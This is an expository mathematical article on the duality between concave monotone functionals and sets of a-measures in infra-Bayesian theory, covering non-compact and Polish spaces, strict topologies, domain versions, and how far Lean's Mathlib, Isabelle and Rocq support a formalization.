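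## Does the duality hold outside compact spaces?

On a non-compact space, a functional h can be concave, monotone, normalized and Lipschitz and still not come from any set of pairs. The duality extends to Polish spaces, a much wider class, if h(fₙ) also tends to h(f) whenever bounded continuous functions f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … decrease pointwise to a continuous function f. On a compact space, this condition holds automatically because such functions converge uniformly by Dini's theorem and h is Lipschitz.

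A **Polish space** is a separable space whose topology comes from a complete metric, meaning one in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together has a limit in the space. Compact metric spaces are Polish, and so are the real line, the natural numbers, and every open subset of a Polish space.

### Why compact spaces are too narrow

Some outcomes, such as a waiting time or a measurement with no fixed upper limit, do not naturally form a compact space. Updating can also turn a compact space into one that is not compact. Suppose X = [0,1] and an outcome x produces the observation with probability L(x) = x. The observation rules out 0, and the remaining interval (0,1] is not compact. Kosoy and Appel originally put the limit point 0 back, but this excludes some functions that the update formula can handle. For example, f(x) = (1 + sin(1/x))/2 oscillates ever faster near 0 and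 has no continuous extension to 0. But the complete plan Lf + (1 − L)g is continuous on [0,1] because the factor x damps the oscillation, so h assigns it a value. If beliefs over (0,1] are allowed, the updated belief can assign a value to f itself.

Some applications need only compact spaces. For instance, *infra bayesian logic* uses compact Polish spaces, which are compact metric spaces without a fixed metric.

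### A belief that no set of measures represents

Let X be the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and let

h(f) = lim inf f(n),

which is the limit of the infimum of f(n), f(n+1), f(n+2), … as n grows. Appel used this functional to show what can go wrong. It is concave and monotone, it has Lipschitz constant 1, and it sends the constants 0 and 1 to themselves.

The functional h can arise as a limit when an agent learns, one step at a time, that the outcome is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. After step n, its credal set Kₙ consists of all distributions on n, n+1, n+2, …, and the worst-case value of f is the infimum of f over those numbers. These values increase to h(f) as n grows. Although h looks like an ordinary belief, the intersection of the sets Kₙ is empty, because a distribution in all of them would have to give every number probability 0.

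Now suppose a pair (m, b) satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f with values in [0,1]. Take any such function g, and let gₙ equal g up to n and 1 afterwards. Then h(gₙ) = 1, so m(gₙ) + b ≥ 1. Because m is countably additive, the mass it puts beyond n tends to 0 as n grows, so m(gₙ) tends to m(g). Therefore m(g) + b ≥ 1. The pair (0, 1) lies above h and attains this bound for every g, so the functional recovered from the set is the constant 1, although h(0) = 0.

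When X is not compact, the proof for compact spaces fails at the step that uses the Riesz representation theorem. The Hahn–Banach theorem still gives a linear functional that is continuous in the sup norm, but this functional need not be integration against a countably additive measure. For example, on the natural numbers, some continuous linear functionals map the constant function 1 to 1 and map every eventually zero function to 0. They correspond to finitely additive measures that give the whole space mass 1 and each number mass 0.

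Allowing finitely additive measures would restore the duality. Kosoy and Appel considered them for handling discontinuous functions, but set them aside because most of measure theory assumes countable additivity.

Lemma 2, on the closedness of upper completions, also fails. Let B consist of the pairs (δₙ, 1/n) and all their weighted averages, including infinite ones. B is closed and convex. Adding the sa-measure (−δₙ, 1) to (δₙ, 1/n) gives (0, 1 + 1/n), so the upper completion of B contains pairs that converge to (0, 1), but not (0, 1) itself. To reach (0, 1) from a pair (μ, b) in B, we must add (−μ, 1 − b), which is an sa-measure only if b = 0, and every pair in B has b > 0. A formal development that keeps [0,1]-valued functions on Polish spaces therefore has to take the closure after each upper completion.

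### The extension of 2020

Kosoy and Appel's second large post on the theory, also from 2020, extends it to Polish spaces and defines h on C_b(X), the space of all bounded continuous functions from X to the real numbers, instead of only functions with values in [0,1]. Because f can now take large values of either sign, the only pairs that can be added without ever lowering m(f) + b are those of the form (0, c) with c ≥ 0. Upper completion therefore only raises b, signed measures are no longer needed, and a minimal point is a pair whose b cannot be lowered.

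This change also makes it much easier to bound the masses, the step where the published proof for compact spaces has its gap. The previous section's scaling argument now applies to h without first extending it, so if h has Lipschitz constant λ₀, every pair above h has mass at most λ₀. But a belief must now include values for payoffs outside [0,1], which an agent with bounded utility never uses.

To replace compactness, Kosoy and Appel require **compact almost-support**: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that, whenever f and g agree on C,

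|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖.

If h is the expectation of a probability distribution, this holds whenever C has probability at least 1 − ε. The lim inf functional violates it. A compact set of natural numbers is finite, so for large n the function equal to 0 up to n and 1 afterwards agrees with the zero function on that set. The two functions are at distance 1, and their lim infs also differ by 1.

The extended theorem matches functionals with sets of a-measures. The functionals must be concave, monotone, normalized and Lipschitz, and have compact almost-support. The sets must be normalized, closed, convex and upper-complete in the new sense, and the measures in each set must lie within a compact set of measures.

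Appel later called the duality for Polish spaces "subtly wrong", because the proof had given C_b(X) the wrong topology. The lim inf functional is a counterexample to any version without compact almost-support, but not to the version with it. The theorem as stated is true, and the sup norm is enough to prove it.

Let φ be a linear functional supplied by Hahn–Banach in the sup norm, with φ(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Monotonicity makes φ non-negative on non-negative functions. If f vanishes on the compact set C for a given ε, then tf agrees with 0 on C for every t > 0, so

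φ(tf) + b ≥ h(tf) ≥ −εt‖f‖.

Dividing by t and letting t tend to infinity gives φ(f) ≥ −ε‖f‖. The same argument applies to −f, so φ puts weight at most ε outside C. This holds for every ε, so φ is integration against a countably additive measure.

The same set C works for every pair above h. By Prokhorov's theorem, a collection of measures on a Polish space lies within a compact set exactly when their masses have a common bound and, for every ε, a single compact set contains all but ε of each measure's mass. So the measures in H lie within a compact set. Conversely, if they do, the theorem gives a compact set C containing all but ε of each measure's mass. Changing f outside C then changes each m(f) + b, and hence their infimum, by at most ε times the size of the change in f. By the previous section's standard, the error Appel identified can be repaired.

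Kosoy and Appel prove that updating preserves compact almost-support. If two functions agree wherever L is at least δ, the corresponding complete plans differ by at most δ times the distance between the functions, because L multiplies the difference. A thin region next to the outcomes that the observation ruled out therefore has little effect on the updated belief. In the example with L(x) = x, C can be a closed interval from a small positive number to 1.

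### The corrected topology

Appel's correction gives C_b(X) the strict topology. A sequence fₙ converges strictly to f if it converges uniformly on every compact subset of X and the functions fₙ have a common bound. On the natural numbers, the functions equal to 0 up to n and 1 afterwards converge strictly to 0, although each is at distance 1 from 0 in the sup norm. Strict convergence of fₙ to f is necessary and sufficient for μₙ(fₙ) to tend to μ(f) whenever the distributions μₙ converge weakly to μ.

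The 2020 proofs already contained the idea, though not under that name. A step in *lbit proofs 6 propositions 39 47* uses compact almost-support to show that h(fₙ) tends to h(f) when the fₙ have a common bound and converge to f uniformly on compact sets.

According to *A Banach-Dieudonné theorem for the space of bounded continuous functions* (Kraaij, 2016), if X is a separable metric space, the linear functionals on the bounded continuous functions on X that are continuous in the strict topology are the τ-additive Borel measures. On a Polish space, these are the finite signed measures. The Hahn–Banach theorem therefore gives functionals represented by finite signed measures when X is Polish and the strict topology replaces the sup norm.

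Appel's corrected theorem concerns functionals h on C_b(X) that are concave, monotone and Lipschitz with constant 1, with h(0) ≥ 0. Such a functional comes from a set of a-measures exactly when it is "Antiscott-continuous", meaning that it preserves infima of downward-directed families of functions (families in which any two members have a third below both). The running example has slopes as high as 4/3, but the theorem applies once a functional is divided by its Lipschitz constant.

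The definition needs care, because the infimum of a family within C_b(X) may differ from its pointwise infimum. On [0,1], let fₙ(x) = max(0, 1 − n|x − 1/2|), a tent of height 1 that narrows as n grows. A continuous function below all the tents is at most 0 everywhere except possibly at 1/2, and by continuity it is at most 0 there too. The infimum within C([0,1]) is therefore the zero function. The expectation functional of the point mass at 1/2, h(f) = f(1/2), is 1 on every tent but 0 on the zero function, so it does not preserve this infimum.

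Appel's definition uses the infimum within C_b(X), so the corrected theorem, read literally, is false even for a point mass. Requiring pointwise convergence, as in the condition at the start of this section, fixes this. On the natural numbers, the infimum within C_b(X) is the same as the pointwise infimum, so the lim inf example is unaffected. A proof assistant would expose the mistake by rejecting a proof that confused the two infima, since the order on continuous functions and the order on their values are separate structures.

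With pointwise limits, one direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose h comes from a set of a-measures and fₙ decreases to f at every point. For any ε > 0, choose a pair (m, b) in the set with m(f) + b < h(f) + ε. By countable additivity, m(fₙ) tends to m(f), so h(fₙ) < h(f) + 2ε for large n. Monotonicity gives h(fₙ) ≥ h(f), so h(fₙ) tends to h(f).

The other direction is harder because sequences are awkward to use in the strict topology. Appel suspected that a set could contain the limit of every strictly convergent sequence in it without being closed, as can happen in the weak topology on signed measures. To apply Hahn–Banach, we need the region on or below the graph of h to be closed, not just sequentially closed.

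Nendel (2022) showed in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b* that, on a Polish space, a monotone functional is continuous from below exactly when it is lower semicontinuous in the mixed topology, also called the strict topology. Applying this to the functional f ↦ −h(−f) shows that h is continuous along decreasing sequences exactly when it is upper semicontinuous in the same topology. With this, the separation argument for compact spaces carries over. The measures it produces are non-negative for the same reason as in the exercise version of the theorem, where f can also take any value.

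Nendel also identified the mixed topology as the Mackey topology for the pairing of C_b(X) with the countably additive signed measures. The Mackey topology is the finest locally convex topology whose continuous linear functionals are exactly those measures. A finer one, such as the sup-norm topology on a non-compact space, has additional continuous linear functionals.

*Representation of increasing convex functionals* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2015) proves related results, representing these functionals by countably additive measures under conditions on sequences. The published literature matters because Appel's own proofs ran to 115 pages and were available only on request. Someone formalizing the extended duality could follow Nendel's theorem and the separation argument instead.

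### How much ignorance the definition allows

Continuity along decreasing sequences guarantees that a set of pairs exists, but the set may be very large. Total ignorance about a natural number corresponds to the functional h(f) = inf f(n), which comes from the set of all distributions on the natural numbers. This functional lacks compact almost-support, because changing f at a single number outside a finite set C can lower the infimum as far as we like. It is also not continuous along increasing sequences, because the functions equal to 1 up to k and 0 afterwards increase to the constant 1 as k grows, but each has infimum 0.

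Appel proved that a functional satisfying the corrected theorem's basic conditions is continuous in the strict topology exactly when it preserves both increasing and decreasing limits. In terms of sets, preserving increasing limits means that, for any bound on b, the minimal points within that bound lie in a compact set.

This is weaker than the 2020 condition, as the functional h(f) = inf (f(n) + n − 1) shows. It comes from the pairs (δₙ, n − 1), and a large n affects it only when f(n) is very low. If |f| is at most R, no n above 2R + 1 can affect the infimum, so a finite set is enough for each bound R, but no finite set C works for every R. Suppose f is −R at a single number n outside C and 0 elsewhere. Then h(f) differs from h(0) by R − n + 1 when R ≥ n − 1, and for any ε < 1 this difference exceeds εR once R is large enough.

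| Functional on the natural numbers | Preserves decreasing limits | Preserves increasing limits | Compact almost-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| lim inf f(n) | No | No | No |
| inf f(n) | Yes | No | No |
| inf (f(n) + n − 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum of f(n)/2ⁿ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Appel's revised definition of an inframeasure requires strict continuity, so it admits the last two functionals and excludes total ignorance about the natural numbers. The duality needs only the first of the three properties. Appel reported that for functionals defined only on [0,1]-valued functions, strict continuity is still equivalent to preserving both kinds of limit, but some of the other equivalences fail. A formalizer therefore cannot simply restrict the results for C_b(X) to this case.

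### Beliefs about the output of a program

Computer scientists use partially ordered sets called domains to describe computations that may be unfinished. For example, the finite and infinite bit strings form a domain when each string is ordered above its opening segments. A program that has printed 01 so far may go on to produce any string above 01. The appropriate functions on a domain are Scott-continuous. For bit strings, this means that more output never lowers a function's value, and that its value at an infinite string is the limit of its values at the string's opening segments.

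Neither the compact nor the Polish version of the duality applies here. In the Scott topology, every open set that contains 01 also contains all its extensions, so no metric can produce this topology. The functions also form a cone rather than a vector space. One can add them and multiply them by non-negative numbers, but not always subtract them, because the negative of an increasing function is decreasing. Appel therefore adapted one of Walter Roth's Hahn–Banach theorems for locally convex cones.

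The result, Theorem 7 in Appel's numbering, is a sandwich theorem. Let X be compact and locally compact, but not necessarily Hausdorff, and let ψ and φ be functionals that send Scott-continuous functions from X to (−∞, ∞] to values in (−∞, ∞]. If ψ is concave and Scott-continuous, φ is convex, and ψ ≤ φ, then some affine Scott-continuous functional lies between them. The theorem also holds with [0, ∞] in place of (−∞, ∞] throughout.

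To prove the duality for an inframeasure ψ, fix a function f₀ and let φ equal ψ(f₀) at f₀ and ∞ everywhere else. This φ is convex and lies above ψ, so some affine functional above ψ equals ψ at f₀. Hence ψ is the pointwise minimum of the affine functionals above it, which is Appel's Corollary 1. Appel states the corollary for ω-BC domains, such as the bit strings, which have a countable base and a least upper bound for every set that has any upper bound. Such a domain has a least element (for bit strings, the empty string), and the only open set containing it is the whole space. Every open cover therefore includes the whole space, so every such domain is compact.

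The infimum is always attained in this argument, whereas for √t on [0,1] it is not attained at 0, because functionals with values in [0, ∞] can have infinite slope. If X is a single point and ψ(t) = √t on [0, ∞], the only affine functional above ψ that touches it at 0 equals 0 at t = 0 and ∞ everywhere else. This functional corresponds to a measure of infinite mass, so this version needs more than the a-measures of the compact theory, which have finite mass.

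Domains also handle total ignorance differently. A domain can include an element ⊥ below all the natural numbers, representing a program that has not yet returned a number. Scott-continuity requires f(⊥) ≤ f(n) for every n, so f(⊥) is a lower bound on the payoff. The functional f ↦ f(⊥), which comes from a single point mass at ⊥, can then represent total ignorance. If f(⊥) is the infimum of the f(n), this functional gives the same worst-case value as the set of all distributions on the natural numbers. The lim inf functional is still excluded because it does not preserve increasing limits.

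Credal sets on a compact metric space can be ordered by information, with smaller sets higher and the set of all distributions at the bottom. If evidence narrows the range for a coin's probability of heads from [0.28, 0.7] to [0.4, 0.5], the worst-case value of a bet paying 1 on heads rises from 0.28 to 0.4. A decreasing sequence of credal sets has a nonempty intersection by compactness, and the worst-case value of each f over the intersection is the limit of its worst-case values over the sequence. The sets Kₙ from the lim inf example show that this fails on the natural numbers, where an agent can keep learning forever and have no credal set that agrees with everything it has learned.

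## Do proof libraries have the functional analysis that the duality needs?

Mathlib has almost everything the duality needs. The main gap is the theorem that every continuous linear functional on C(X) is integration against a finite signed measure, which the published proof uses. Yoh Tanimoto, a Mathlib contributor, still listed the complex-valued form as work to do in the May 2026 talk *Introduction to Lean theorem prover*. But because h is monotone, the proof can avoid this theorem by using only positive functionals, and Mathlib has the representation theorem for those. Isabelle also has the theorem for positive functionals, but a development there would probably have to start by proving Hahn–Banach separation in infinite dimensions. Rocq would probably need the most new work.

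Dates in the table refer to the latest documentation or statement about each result. Undated entries are long-standing parts of Mathlib, although theorem names sometimes change.

| Tool | Where the duality uses it | Result in Mathlib, and its generality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed measures | Definition of an sa-measure | `SignedMeasure`, on any measurable space | Merged |
| Jordan decomposition | Negative mass N(m) | `SignedMeasure.toJordanDecomposition`, for every signed measure | Merged |
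| Integral against a signed measure | The value m(f) | `VectorMeasure.integral`, also for vector-valued measures | Merged (June 2026) |
| Riesz theorem for positive functionals | Turning positive functionals into measures | `RealRMK.rieszMeasure`, on locally compact Hausdorff spaces | Merged, with uniqueness (March 2026) |
| Whole dual of C(X) as signed measures | Turning a separating hyperplane into a pair (m, b) | Planned for complex functionals | To do (May 2026); avoidable |
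| Weakly continuous functionals are evaluations | Theorem 1 | `LinearMap.rightDualEquiv`, for a separating bilinear pairing | Merged |
| Hahn–Banach separation | Both directions of the duality | `geometric_hahn_banach_point_closed`, in real locally convex spaces | Merged |
| Convex conjugates and Fenchel–Moreau | Recovering h from H | None known in infinite dimensions | Avoidable |
| Zorn's lemma | Existence of minimal points | `zorn_le_nonempty₀`, for partial orders | Merged; avoidable |
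| Density of continuous functions in L¹ | N(m) as a supremum over continuous functions | `Integrable.exists_boundedContinuous_integral_sub_le`, for weakly regular measures on normal spaces | Merged |

### Signed measures and their integrals

Mathlib has separate types for measures and signed measures. A `Measure` takes values in [0, ∞], and adding the hypothesis `IsProbabilityMeasure` makes it a probability distribution, as Degenne (2025) shows in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*. A `SignedMeasure` takes real values, and Mathlib's *Vector-valued measures* defines it as a special case of a countably additive function from sets to vectors. Mathlib's *The semivariation of a vector measure* proves that such functions are always bounded, so every signed measure in Mathlib is finite, as the duality requires.

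Mathlib's *Jordan decomposition* contains a proof that every signed measure is the difference of exactly one pair of mutually singular measures, meaning measures concentrated on disjoint sets. The negative mass N(m) of a signed measure m is the total mass of the subtracted measure.

Moving between the types for measures and signed measures takes care. In the type `Measure`, subtraction cannot produce a negative value, so μ − ν means the smallest measure τ with μ ≤ τ + ν. There, 2δ₀ − 0.5δ₁ equals 2δ₀, and Lean reports no error. A signed measure also gives every non-measurable set the value 0, while a measure may give such a set a positive value, so a proof can compare the two only on measurable sets.

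Hahn–Banach needs a real vector space. Measures don't form one, because a nonzero measure times −1 is not a measure, so a set of a-measures has to be converted to the type of signed measures, which do form a vector space, before the theorem applies. Mathlib's type `FiniteMeasure` has the topology of weak convergence, but signed measures don't automatically inherit it.

Mathlib added the integral m(f) recently. When Butterley (2025) asked in *Integral with respect to a complex measure* how Mathlib should define such integrals, there were three candidates: multiply f by a density and integrate against the total variation, integrate against the two Jordan parts separately, or build the integral directly from functions with finitely many values.

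Jordan parts seem the simplest way to handle signed measures, but they make additivity in m awkward to prove, because the parts of m + n need not be the sums of the parts of m and n. For instance, δ₀ + (−δ₀) is zero, so its positive part is zero, but the positive parts of δ₀ and −δ₀ add up to δ₀. Proving that (m + n)(f) = m(f) + n(f) therefore requires rearranging m + n into equations between non-negative measures.

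Mathlib adopted the direct construction. Its *Integral of vector-valued function against vector measure* allows both the function and the measure to be vector-valued, using a bilinear pairing to multiply their values. For a real function and a signed measure, the pairing is ordinary multiplication. By May 2026, the file included the result that the integral is linear in the function, and the June 2026 version added results about sums and multiples of measures.

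The definition of integrability also changed between those versions, from one that took the pairing as an argument in May to one that depended only on the function and the measure in June. Code written against the May version would need small repairs. In both versions, the integral of a non-integrable function is 0 by convention, so many lemmas require a proof of integrability. A continuous function on a compact space is bounded and a signed measure has finite total variation, so a formalizer can cover every m(f) in the duality with a single proof of integrability.

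Total variation has two definitions. According to *Total variation for complex measures (and vector measures)* (Butterley, 2025), the definition for signed measures adds the two Jordan parts, while the general definition has to be a supremum over partitions of a set. The two agree for signed measures, but a proof that uses the Jordan decomposition for N(m) and the general definition for integrability needs a lemma to connect them.

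### Riesz representation

Mathlib's *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for real-linear functionals* states that, for any locally compact Hausdorff space X, positive linear functionals on C_c(X,ℝ) correspond one-to-one with regular measures on X. A functional is positive if it maps non-negative functions to non-negative numbers, and C_c(X,ℝ) is the space of continuous real functions on X that vanish outside some compact set. A measure is regular if, roughly, open sets approximate the measure of a set from outside and compact sets approximate it from inside.

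If X is a compact metric space, every continuous function has compact support and every finite Borel measure is regular, so this is exactly the theorem the duality needs. But C(X) and C_c(X,ℝ) are different types, so a proof has to transfer a functional on C(X) to C_c(X,ℝ) before applying the theorem, then transfer the resulting formula back.

Mismatches like these have already made extra work for Mathlib's contributors. In July 2025 the theorem lacked uniqueness, and Lin (2025), in *Uniqueness in Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem*, offered to add it. Lin submitted the proof eight days after raising the question. The existing version represented a positive functional as a linear functional with a separate proof of positivity, because it predated Mathlib's type of positive linear maps. Another change therefore had to convert the theorem to the new type. Tanimoto also found that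 Mathlib had the order and the addition on C(X), but not the fact that adding the same function to both sides preserves an inequality.

Mathlib also has a version for non-negative functions, the *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for ℝ≥0*, which covers functionals that are linear only over the non-negative reals. The usual proof obtains an equality by applying one inequality to both f and −f. Because −f is not available in this setting, Mathlib's proof translates the problem into real-valued functions and back. The real-valued version is more convenient for the duality because Hahn–Banach supplies real linear functionals.

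Identifying the whole dual of C(X) takes more. *The Spectral Theorem*, the written plan of a Lean project, sets out a proof for bounded complex functionals that follows Walter Rudin's textbook, with some details still marked as to do. Given a functional Φ, the plan defines a positive functional by

Λ(f) = the supremum of |Φ(g)| over all continuous g with |g| ≤ f,

for f ≥ 0. The main work is to show that Λ(f₁ + f₂) = Λ(f₁) + Λ(f₂). If |g| ≤ f₁ + f₂, one can split g into

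f₁g/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂g/(f₁ + f₂),

setting both pieces to 0 where f₁ + f₂ = 0. The pieces are continuous, and their absolute values are at most f₁ and f₂. This gives one inequality, and combining a nearly optimal g for f₁ with one for f₂ gives the other. The Riesz theorem for positive functionals then provides a measure λ for Λ. Finally, the plan recovers Φ by finding a complex density with respect to λ, using the dual of L¹(λ).

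For real functionals, the last stage is unnecessary. Since Φ(f) ≤ Λ(f) for every f ≥ 0, the functional Λ − Φ is also positive. The Riesz theorem gives a measure for Λ and another for Λ − Φ, and their difference represents Φ. For example, if Φ(f) = 2f(0) − 0.5f(1), then Λ(f) = 2f(0) + 0.5f(1) and (Λ − Φ)(f) = f(1), so Φ is integration against (2δ₀ + 0.5δ₁) − δ₁.

Uniqueness also follows from the positive case. If signed measures m and n have the same integrals, then so do the non-negative measures m₊ + n₋ and n₊ + m₋, where subscripts mark positive and negative parts. These two measures are therefore equal, and so m = n. So someone who wanted the whole dual for this project could prove the real version without waiting for the complex one.

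### Hahn–Banach on pairs

The proof of the duality uses the Hahn–Banach theorem in two spaces. It separates a pair (m, b) from a closed convex set of pairs to show that different sets have different expectation functionals, and it separates a point from the region on or below the graph of h to recover h from H. Mathlib's theorem `geometric_hahn_banach_point_closed` covers both uses because it holds in every real locally convex space.

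To use the theorem on pairs, one has to put the weak topology on them. Mathlib can build it from a bilinear pairing, which here is

⟨(m, b), (g, c)⟩ = m(g) + cb,

where g is in C(X) and c is a real number. The resulting type, `WeakBilin`, has the same elements as the original type but carries the weak topology. A real vector space with this topology is automatically locally convex, as the theorem requires.

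A general fact about weak topologies also shortens Theorem 1, in which Kosoy and Appel describe the functionals that are non-negative on every sa-measure. Suppose φ is a weakly continuous linear functional on pairs. By continuity at zero, there are finitely many functions f₁, …, f_r such that |φ(m, b)| < 1 whenever b and all the m(fᵢ) are small enough. If b and the m(fᵢ) are all zero, every multiple of (m, b) also satisfies this condition, so φ(m, b) must be 0. By linear algebra, φ is then a combination of those r + 1 quantities:

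φ(m, b) = c₁m(f₁) + … + c_r m(f_r) + cb = m(g) + cb,

where g = c₁f₁ + … + c_r f_r. So every weakly continuous functional is evaluation at some (g, c). If φ is non-negative on the sa-measures (δₓ, 0) and (−δₓ, 1), then 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ c, and Theorem 1 follows as before.

The published proof omits the step from point masses to arbitrary signed measures. This route doesn't need that step, because the formula for φ covers every signed measure. Mathlib's version, `LinearMap.rightDualEquiv`, also needs the pairing to separate the pairs (g, c), meaning that no nonzero (g, c) gives 0 against every (m, b). Testing on the point masses and on (0, 1) proves this.

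### Avoiding Fenchel–Moreau and the whole dual

The general Fenchel–Moreau theorem is stronger than the duality needs. It allows a convex function F to take the value +∞, and says that the affine functions below F determine it even at points where F is +∞. At those points the separating hyperplane can be vertical, and so not the graph of a function, in which case a proof has to tilt it by adding a multiple of a non-vertical one. A formalizer also has to work with extended real numbers and decide what ∞ − ∞ means. Mathlib defines it as −∞, which can make a formula for the conjugate wrong without causing an error.

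The duality only has to recover h on C(X,[0,1]), where h is finite, so no vertical hyperplane arises in the separation argument given earlier in place of Fenchel–Moreau. That argument still uses the whole dual of C(X), because the separating hyperplane may correspond to any continuous linear functional.

Extending h before separating makes every such functional positive. For each continuous f ≥ 0, let

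k(f) = h(min(f, 1)),

where min(f, 1) lowers any value above 1 to 1. On C(X,[0,1]), k is the same as h. It is continuous because cutting off two functions at 1 never moves them further apart. It is also concave. For any f, g ≥ 0 and any p between 0 and 1,

min(pf + (1−p)g, 1) ≥ p·min(f, 1) + (1−p)·min(g, 1),

and since h is monotone and concave, applying h to both sides gives the inequality for k.

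Now take f₀ in C(X,[0,1]) and r > h(f₀). The points (f, t) with f ≥ 0 and t ≤ k(f) form a closed convex set that does not contain (f₀, r). Separating them gives an affine function ψ(f) = ℓ(f) + b that is above k for all f ≥ 0 and below r at f₀. If f ≥ 0 and t > 0, then

t·ℓ(f) + b ≥ k(tf) ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t tend to infinity gives ℓ(f) ≥ 0. Taking f = 0 gives b ≥ 0. Mathlib's Riesz theorem therefore represents ℓ by a finite measure. The resulting a-measure is above h everywhere and below r at f₀. Since r can be arbitrarily close to h(f₀), the a-measures in H are enough to recover h.

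In the running example, the pair (1, −1/4; 3/4) belongs to H even though its measure is negative at the second outcome. Its value at (0, 2) is 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4, which is less than k(0, 2) = h(0, 1) = 1/2. The pair is above h on the unit square but not above k, so the separation argument cannot produce it.

The same extension shows that minimal points are a-measures. Let φ be the affine function of any pair in H. The points (f, t) with f strictly positive everywhere and t < k(f) form an open convex set. This set is disjoint from the convex set of points with f in C(X,[0,1]) and t ≥ φ(f), because φ is never below h. Mathlib's `geometric_hahn_banach_open` therefore gives a hyperplane separating the two sets. The hyperplane can't be vertical, since both sets contain points over the constant function 1/2, so it is the graph of an affine function ψ with ψ ≥ k for all f ≥ 0 and ψ ≤ φ on C(X,[0,1]).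 By the calculation above, ψ corresponds to an a-measure. This a-measure belongs to H and the original pair lies above it, so if the original pair is minimal, the two are equal.

A similar extension handles the bounded case, where the published argument has its gap. If h is Lipschitz with constant L, define for every f in C(X)

k_L(f) = the supremum of h(g) − L·max(0, sup(g − f)) over all g in C(X,[0,1]),

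where sup(g − f) is the largest value of g − f on X. The earlier repair subtracted L times the distance between f and g. This version subtracts something only where g is greater than f, which makes k_L monotone. It is also concave, finite and continuous, and it agrees with h on C(X,[0,1]) because

h(g) ≤ h(max(f, g)) ≤ h(f) + L·max(0, sup(g − f)).

Suppose ℓ(f) + b ≥ k_L(f) for every f in C(X). For f ≥ 0, taking g = 0 shows that k_L(tf) ≥ 0, so ℓ is positive as before. For the constant function −t, taking g = 0 gives −t·ℓ(1) + b ≥ −Lt, and letting t tend to infinity gives ℓ(1) ≤ L. Separating the region strictly below the graph of k_L from the region on or above the graph of φ therefore shows in one step that every minimal point is an a-measure with mass at most L.

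If X is a single point and h(t) = t, then L = 1 and k_L(t) = min(t, 1). The line 2 − t stayed above the extension used in the earlier repair, but it is below k_L at t = 3. Such lines can no longer appear, so the proof doesn't have to remove negative parts.

With these arguments, the duality needs the Riesz theorem only for positive functionals. Signed measures still appear in the definition of H and in the proof that different sets have different functionals, but that proof needs only the evaluation result for the weak topology. One could also define the pairs with continuous linear functionals ℓ on C(X) instead of signed measures, requiring ℓ(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1]). The convex analysis would then involve no measures, and one would apply the Riesz theorem at the end to turn the minimal points into a-measures. Proving later that every ℓ is given by a signed measure would show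 that this version is equivalent to the original.

### Zorn's lemma and density in L¹

Zorn's lemma is easy to apply in Mathlib. The library states it for maximal elements, so a proof about minimal points has to reverse the order, as Kosoy and Appel do. The shorter argument given earlier would save work in Lean, but it would not reduce the assumptions behind the theorem, because Lean's standard foundations already include the axiom of choice.

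Kosoy and Appel use the density of continuous functions in L¹ to approximate the negative mass N(m). L¹(μ) is the space of functions whose absolute value has a finite integral against μ, and density means that continuous functions can approximate any of them with the integral of the absolute error as small as we like. Kosoy and Appel take μ to be the total variation of m and approximate the function that is 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere. Cutting off the approximations at 0 and 1 gives functions f in C(X,[0,1]) with m(f) arbitrarily close to −N(m).

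Mathlib's approximation theorem applies because finite Borel measures on a metric space are weakly regular, meaning that open sets approximate measurable sets from outside and closed sets approximate open sets from inside. The duality uses the theorem only to show that b ≥ N(m) is equivalent to m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1]). If a formalizer defines sa-measures by the inequalities m(f) + b ≥ 0, the theorem is needed only to show that this definition matches the published one.

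### Isabelle and Rocq

In the next table, "none known" does not mean that no such proof exists, since formalizations outside the main libraries are easy to miss.

| Tool | Isabelle and its Archive of Formal Proofs | Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Signed measures | Hahn and Jordan decompositions | Charges and the Hahn decomposition |
| Riesz theorem for positive functionals | Archive entry (2024), locally compact Hausdorff spaces | None known |
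| Whole dual of C(X) | None known | None known |
| Weakly continuous functionals are evaluations | None known | None known |
| Hahn–Banach | Extension theorem; separation in Euclidean spaces | Extension theorem; no general separation theorem known |
| Convex conjugates and Fenchel–Moreau in infinite dimensions | None known | None known |
| Zorn's lemma | In the main library | In the library of classical set theory |
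| Density of continuous functions in L¹ | None known in this generality | None known in this generality |

Isabelle's Riesz theorem is comparable to Mathlib's. The Archive entry *Riesz Representation* gives a unique measure for each positive functional on continuous complex functions with compact support. It also includes the version of Urysohn's lemma that the proof needs, which constructs continuous functions equal to 1 on a compact set and 0 outside a larger open set. Hirata (2025) reports in *Formalized Foundations for Higher-Order Probability Theory* that the theorem and its lemmas take about nine pages in Rudin's book but more than 2,100 lines in Isabelle. Hirata needed the theorem, along with a special case of the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, to prove Prokhorov's theorem.

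Isabelle lacks the separation form of Hahn–Banach. The extension form extends a linear functional from a subspace to the whole space while keeping it below a given sublinear function. To separate two convex sets with it, one chooses a suitable open convex set containing 0 and assigns to each vector the factor by which that set must be scaled to reach it. This function, the gauge, is sublinear. A functional defined on a suitable line then extends to the whole space without exceeding the gauge, and the extension separates the two sets. The argument is standard, but it requires a formal theory of locally convex spaces, including the weak topology on pairs.

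Another difficulty in Isabelle is that its type classes attach only one topology to each type, while the duality needs both a norm topology and a weak one. Hirata met a similar restriction with Polish spaces, because the type-class version required a fixed metric and could not treat subspaces directly. Hirata solved this by treating a topology as an object with an explicit underlying set. The same approach would allow several topologies on signed measures, but theorems stated for type classes would need translating. Lean instead puts the weak topology on a second type with the same elements.

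For Rocq, the relevant library is MathComp-Analysis. *A Progress Report on Formalization of Measure Theory with MathComp-Analysis* (Ishiguro and Affeldt, 2023) describes adding charges (signed measures), the Hahn decomposition and the Radon–Nikodym theorem. The Jordan parts come from restricting a charge to the positive and negative sets of its Hahn decomposition. The library has grown since that report, so it may now contain more than the table shows.

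According to Degenne, developers in Isabelle and Rocq formalized Markov kernels, which describe random transitions between spaces, mostly to define what probabilistic programs mean. That work uses measures and integrals but little of the theory of dual spaces that the duality needs. Contributors to Lean's library, Mathlib, are already building that theory for operator algebras, although Tanimoto counts only about five people working on operator algebras there.

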